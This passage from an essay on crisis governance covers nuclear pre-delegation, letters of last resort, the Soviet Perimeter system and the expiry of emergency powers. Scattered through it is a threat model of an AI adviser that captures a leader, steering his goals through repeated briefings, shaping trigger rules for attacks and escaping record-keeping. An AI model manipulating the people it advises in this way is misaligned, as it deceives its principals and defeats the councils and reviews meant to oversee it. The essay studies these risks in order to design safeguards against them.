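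A government can also refuse to answer a hotline. Beijing suspended one with Washington in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that the two sides agreed in November 2023 to restore it but rarely used it afterwards. Their militaries held the first meeting of a new working group on crisis communication in early November 2026.

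If a leader would keep his safeguards when confident that his rival would too, officials in both states can help by explaining their procedures to each other, taking part in joint exercises and reporting their own accidents promptly. These steps would not prove that a human makes the decisions, but they might raise a leader's confidence that the rival will keep its safeguards from 50% to 70%, which would be enough in the version of the game where trust matters. If the gain from haste is as large as in the prisoner's dilemma, the two states would first have to reduce that gain, and each can start on its own by protecting its forces.

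## Deliberation before the crisis and review after it

However well a state protects its forces, some decisions will leave no time for a debate or a council meeting. The government's council can instead agree months ahead on what to do if an attack comes, and meet afterwards to end any emergency practices the leader adopted.

### Deciding in advance

A conditional instruction has the form "if X happens, do Y". The council chooses X and Y in calm conditions, after hearing from several sources and arguing about them. In the crisis, somebody only has to check whether X has happened. If a subordinate or a machine checks and may then act without asking again, the arrangement is called pre-delegation.

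In the earlier example of an unidentified aircraft, the leader has four minutes. That is too little time for any council to settle whether a government may kill the passengers of a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. Germany debated this question in advance. Its parliament passed a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down such an aircraft, and in 2006 the Constitutional Court struck down the provision because it would use innocent passengers as a mere means of saving others. As a result, a German minister facing this decision at least knows what the law forbids.

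However, the council can approve only a description of a crisis, and the real one may be different.

### Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders

The best-documented conditional instructions let American commanders use nuclear weapons if they could not reach the president. President Eisenhower asked for such a policy in March 1956 and approved the final instructions in late 1959, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998).

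Eisenhower used much of that time to tighten the wording. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes how he tried to ensure that no commander could assume the authority by accident or because of false information. When a draft seemed to extend it to local commanders, he objected that this "would be getting pretty far out." He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and had a senior defence official meet them to check that they all understood the text the same way. A commander's authority lasted only until he could reach the president or a successor.

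President Johnson approved almost the same instructions in March 1964. Bundy summarised them for him that September in *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*.

| Situation | Must the commander try to reach the president? | Permitted targets |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States from air or space, which he could still stop | Not if the delay would let the attack through | Military targets in the air or at sea |
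| Imminent missile attack from the sea | Not if the delay would let the attack through | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Nuclear attack on the United States, calling for retaliation | Yes, by every effort | The Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major American forces abroad or at sea | Yes, as far as he can without losing his command | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

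Commanders had the most freedom where their weapons would do the least harm to civilians. Bundy traced this to Eisenhower, who thought the decision much less serious if only military forces would be hit. A council could likewise grade its instructions by the harm they might do and give a machine or a junior officer authority only over the least harmful steps.

The objections under President Kennedy came more from his advisers than from Kennedy himself. In January 1961 Bundy warned him that a subordinate who faced a large Russian military action and couldn't reach the president could start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy neither withdrew nor replaced the instructions, so they stayed in force through the Berlin and Cuban crises. In January 1963 Robert McNamara, his secretary of defence, worried that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack.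 He concluded that only the president should decide to retaliate. Yet in March 1964 he recommended that Johnson approve the updated instructions, perhaps because he had found no better answer to an attack that killed the president.

Few people could object to pre-delegation because few knew about it. When Barry Goldwater, Johnson's opponent in the 1964 election, talked about it, Johnson said in a speech that he alone controlled nuclear weapons. Bundy advised him to correct this, but Johnson did not. Secrecy of this kind would also weaken a council's advance deliberation, since members can't criticise a plan they are not allowed to read.

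### A plan that did not fit

By October 1968 Johnson's advisers had found a dangerous flaw in the instructions for what commanders should do if the president died or disappeared during an attack. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, explains that commanders were to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and whichever country was responsible. The advisers, including all the Joint Chiefs, asked Johnson to allow a limited response against the country that attacked, and a non-nuclear response to a conventional attack. He approved the changes the next day.

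The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)* describes a more careful early draft, from February 1957, that limited any use to the necessary number and size of weapons and the necessary military targets. Bundy's 1964 summary mentioned retaliation against the Soviet Union but not China, so a president who read only the summary would not have learned that China was also a target.

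The origin of the flaw is still partly secret. Burr points out that the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the US nuclear war plan created in 1960, at first did not distinguish between the Soviet Union and China. Later versions let the president spare a country, but apparently nobody had told commanders to do the same if they acted in his absence. Each document might have looked reasonable on its own.

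George warned that departments under pressure apply existing plans to situations they do not quite fit, and in this case a commander following his orders would have had to do so. A council could look for such cases beforehand by asking one side of a debate to describe situations where the condition holds but the action would be wrong. Considering a single missile launched by accident would have been enough to expose the flaw in the 1968 orders. AI systems could propose hundreds of these cases in an afternoon, and in calm conditions people would have time to check them. The council should also specify what happens if the facts fit no case in the plan. For example, all authority to attack could lapse, leaving only defensive measures.

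### Letters of last resort

Each new British prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each of the country's nuclear-armed submarines. A captain opens the letter only if the crew finds that Britain has been attacked and that no orders are coming, according to Naval Gazing's *Letters of Last Resort* (2026). As far as Forces News could establish, the prime minister can tell the captain to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use his own judgement, or to put the submarine under American or Australian command.

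Before opening a letter, the crew goes through a series of checks, one of which is reportedly whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. This test is crude, but the evidence comes from outside the navy's own communications.

The prime minister writes the letter after a briefing on the damage a Trident missile can do, so he has time to think. But he decides alone, and no council has to approve the letter. If an AI adviser had captured him, it could influence the letter without anyone finding out until after his death. The danger is limited because the letter matters only after an attack has destroyed the government.

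Nobody can review old letters either. When Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer in July 2026, a journalist asked the Ministry of Defence about past letters and the options they contained. Pashby (2026) reports in *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains* that the ministry said it held no such information and did not keep letters once a new version replaced them. One advantage of destroying the letters is that every prime minister has to decide afresh. Eisenhower's instructions, by contrast, remained in force under Kennedy because Kennedy did nothing about them.

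### Perimeter and its automatic trigger

The Soviet Perimeter system relied on an officer in a bunker to make the final decision to launch. The missile specialist Viktor Surikov said in an interview for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) that he and his staff had also designed a version that would act without the officer. If the leaders were dead or out of contact, sensors for light, shaking and radiation would trigger the missiles that broadcast the launch order.

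Surikov said that both the director of his institute and the party official in charge of the arms industry approved the design. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, apparently by then the chief of the general staff, rejected it on the advice of a general he trusted. If this account is right, deliberation in advance worked because the plan needed approval from someone outside the industry that had produced it.

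Other witnesses disagree. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) notes that one general also said the Soviet Union had dropped the automatic trigger because it was too dangerous and unreliable. Several interviewees, however, said it was in place for use only during crises. They were all speaking from memory about a secret system.

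Soviet councils didn't always examine plans so carefully. The same study found that under Leonid Brezhnev the Defence Council approved whatever the heads of the arms industry wanted, including weapons the armed forces had not asked for. Its members had years to debate these choices, so a council can become a formality even without time pressure.

Perimeter also split the decision in two. It lay dormant until a high official switched it on in a crisis, according to Wired magazine, quoted in Isegoria's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009). Leaders could switch it on with weaker evidence than they would need for a launch, because they could switch it off again. But the officer in the bunker would then have had to make the irreversible decision with very little information, and with his superiors silent, he could hardly have checked whether the sensors were right. He might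 have been a minister or a 25-year-old just out of the academy, according to a Wired passage in IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*.

### Who checks the conditions, and who wrote them

An AI system that advises the leader might also decide whether the conditions in the council's instruction hold. Suppose the instruction requires three separate signs of an attack, and each sign appears wrongly in one crisis in a hundred. If the errors are independent, all three signs will be wrong in one crisis in a million. But suppose a single AI system reads all three, and one in ten of its errors on each sign comes from a mistaken view of the whole situation that makes all three readings wrong. All three will then be wrong in about one crisis in a thousand, which is a thousand times as often under the same instruction.

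Vague conditions give the system even more power. Several people can check whether a warhead has exploded on the country's territory, but deciding whether an attack is "imminent", a word Bundy used in his summary, takes judgement. If the instruction depends on such words, the council has in effect delegated the decision to whoever interprets them. For retaliation, Eisenhower insisted that a commander must know in fact that a nuclear attack on the United States had taken place.

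A captured leader, or the adviser that captured him, could also write the plan. The prime minister in the border dispute might propose that the artillery fire across the frontier whenever more than ten foreign soldiers cross it. The rule looks technical, so his council might pass it in a few minutes. A crossing would then trigger an attack that served his altered goals, without anyone having to approve it at the time. This could happen even after he had left office.

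The council could test such a rule against past incidents. Suppose there were 40 incidents at the border in the last ten years, and troops following the rule would have opened fire in six of them, including two in which lost patrols turned back. Members would know this before they voted. Someone other than the leader's usual adviser should choose the incidents and count the results. This is one of the few checks on a captured leader that a government can carry out without time pressure, but it works only if the council can reject the rule.

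### A first response that the council can take back

If the council can't foresee every case, it can limit what anyone may do before it meets. Suppose the council in the border dispute has seven members and approves this instruction for an attack at night.

| Part | What the instruction provides |
|---|---|
| Condition | A border post reports that at least 100 armed soldiers have crossed, and a drone operator who has not heard the report sees them too |
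| Allowed at once | Move reserves to positions 10 kilometres behind the border, put aircraft on alert, evacuate villages and call the neighbour's government |
| Allowed in self-defence | Fire at soldiers who have crossed and are attacking |
| Forbidden until the council agrees | Fire or send troops across the border |
| Meeting | By telephone within three hours, with the consent of at least four members |
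| Missing members | Deputies named in advance take their places |
| End | The emergency permissions lapse after six hours unless the council extends them, but the ban on crossing the border and the right of self-defence remain |

The duty officer can act on this within minutes without consulting an AI system or the prime minister. If the soldiers turn out to be lost, the reserves go back to barracks and the villagers go home. Self-defence can't be undone if it kills people, but it keeps the fighting on one side of the border. The reserves stay well back because the neighbour might take a move to the frontier as preparation for an attack, as governments did with each other's mobilisations in 1914.

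Waiting for the council has a cost if the invasion is real. Let p be the probability that it is real, d the loss from waiting three hours in that case, and M the loss from attacking the neighbour by mistake. Waiting is better if

(1 − p)M > pd

which is the same as p < M / (M + d). If M is 200 and d is 40, the government should wait unless it is more than 83% sure that the invasion is real. If moving the reserves and evacuating the villages cuts d to 10, it should wait unless it is more than 95% sure. The reversible steps therefore protect the country and also make the council's three hours easier to defend. The numbers are invented, and a captured leader would probably put M too low, which is a reason for the council to estimate it in advance.

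This method works less well for the aircraft heading for the capital. Fighters can intercept it, controllers can keep calling the crew, and guards can move people out of the likely target. But if none of that resolves the question, no reversible step is left in the last minute. The council can prepare for that minute only by settling beforehand who decides, on what evidence, and what that person may never do.

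### Whether emergency arrangements end

If a leader bypasses a safeguard during a crisis, somebody has to restore it afterwards. The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that this tends to happen only in part. In his account, the American government took on new powers in the world wars and the Depression, then gave up some of them but never returned to its earlier path, because people had become used to the new powers and those who gained from them defended them. Employers still withhold income tax from wages, for example, under a system Congress introduced in 1943 to pay for the war. But wartime rationing ended, and government might have grown without any crises, so one country's history can't establish whether crises permanently expand government power.

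Comparisons between countries suggest that emergencies can do lasting harm to democracy. In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), the political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency than without one. Part of this link may exist because leaders who already want more power have a reason to declare an emergency.

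Emergency bodies can also take on new tasks. After the attacks of September 2001 and two political murders at home, the Dutch government appointed a national coordinator for counterterrorism. Within a few years the coordinator also dealt with public order and wider security issues, and the coordinator's organisation now houses the centre where ministers meet in a crisis. Boin, Kuipers and Wolbers (2024) describe this as part of a general drift towards central control in *The politics of crisis management in the Netherlands*. They call it an interpretation, since nobody can directly measure whether a growing sense of crisis caused the change.

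In 1973 a US Senate committee discovered that four national emergencies were still in effect, including the banking emergency President Roosevelt declared in 1933. Congress ended them with a 1976 law, as Becky Little recounts for the History channel's website. Under that law an emergency lapses after a year by default, and Congress has a procedure for ending it sooner, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*.

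In practice, presidents renew national emergencies. The one that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 is still in force, and its latest renewal, in November 2025, took it into its 47th year, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*. *National Emergencies, and More from CRS* (Aftergood, 2019) summarises a February 2019 count by the Congressional Research Service, which found at least 30 emergencies in effect and 21 that had ended, so about three in five were still running. Two years later, 38 were in effect (FAS, 2021).

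These numbers overstate the danger in one way. Most of the 38 emergencies freeze foreigners' property or restrict financial dealings with them, rather than imposing martial law on Americans, and presidents renew them because sanctions depend on them. But the figures show that an expiry date achieves little if the person who benefits can extend it with a signature. When President Biden extended the emergency of September 2001 for another year in 2024, the main reason in his notice was the continuing terrorist threat. Counsel Stack's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies* reprints the text.

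Leaders may also come to see more emergencies because emergencies give them power. Justice Robert Jackson warned in 1952 that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies." *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) quotes this line against President Trump. Trump declared 21 emergencies in his first term and the first part of his second, compared with 12 in Barack Obama's eight years, according to WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate*.

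A leader's reliance on one AI adviser would be harder to end than a legal emergency. Presidents have to declare emergencies publicly, so Congress can count them. But a prime minister could stop consulting his ministers and ask the same AI system every day instead, without anyone having to announce it.

### Rules that do not depend on the leader

A government could write rules in advance for ending such a practice. The possible rules differ mainly in how much they rely on the leader to apply them to himself.

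| Rule | How the leader could defeat it | Does it depend on his cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date that he can extend | Sign a renewal | Entirely |
| Expiry unless a council or parliament votes to renew | Control the majority, or ignore the expiry | Little, if officials refuse orders after that date |
| Inquiry that parliament sets up afterwards | Have his party delay it or narrow its questions | Often |
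| Review by a permanent independent body | Withhold papers or cut its budget | Partly |
| Records of AI advice kept by his own staff | Leave things out | Entirely |
| Automatic records held by an outside body | Use a different AI system | Partly |

Whether Congress has to vote to end an emergency or to renew it makes a large difference, because that decides who has to gather a majority. Congress can vote to end an American emergency, but since a Supreme Court ruling in 1983 the president can veto the resolution. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so 34 of the 100 senators can keep an emergency going. In 2019 Congress voted to end Trump's emergency on the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override him. If emergencies lapsed unless both houses renewed them, the president would need a majority in each.

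For AI advice, the rule could let the leader act without his council for 30 days after a crisis begins, with only the council able to extend this period. A general who gets an order on day 31 without the council's consent would know it is invalid. This protects the council only if he is willing to refuse, but he can point to the date and doesn't have to judge whether the leader has changed.

Dutch experience suggests that the reviewing body should exist before the crisis. Parliament's inquiry into the response to Covid-19 stalled when the parties could not agree on how to organise it. Meanwhile, the Dutch Safety Board, which has had a legal mandate since 2005 to investigate any safety incident independently, had published three reports on the response. Boin and colleagues add that inquiries had become politically charged because they could bring down ministers, so a leader with something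 to hide has good reason to prefer an inquiry that needs his party's agreement.

A reviewer can do little without records. A useful record would include the leader's questions, the AI's full answers, the instructions that shaped them, the version of the model and what the leader then decided. The council could then reword the question more neutrally, put it to the same system and to others, and see whether the advice changes. The government would have to keep a working copy of the model, because companies withdraw old versions. A leader can still avoid this record-keeping by using his own phone. The House Democrats who wanted to see Trump's conversations with Grok could only write and ask for them.

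### What a late review can still change

A review cannot undo an irreversible act, so the council has to set limits on such acts before the crisis. After the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, killing 290 people, the navy's investigators explained the mistake within weeks, and the United States agreed to compensate the families in 1996. Knowing that an inquiry will follow may make a leader more careful beforehand, but it is unlikely to restrain one who is sure that events will prove him right.

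When an adviser captures a leader slowly, a review has more time to work, because no single conversation completes the capture. A leader who gets a briefing from the same adviser every morning has had about 30 if the emergency practice ends after 30 days, and about 730 if it lasts two years. A council that meets a month late can still prevent most of those 730 briefings. A break from the adviser might also help the leader recover his earlier views, though nobody has tested this after months of daily use.

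The reviewers would need to know what the leader wanted before he began to rely on the system. He could write this down on taking office, in a sealed letter kept by the council. The prime minister in the border dispute would have listed the terms he was ready to accept from the neighbour. When he refused those terms two years later, the council could open the letter and ask him why. He might have a good answer, such as that the neighbour had since broken a ceasefire. If he could only say that accepting would look weak, the members could search the record for the briefings where that idea first appeared.
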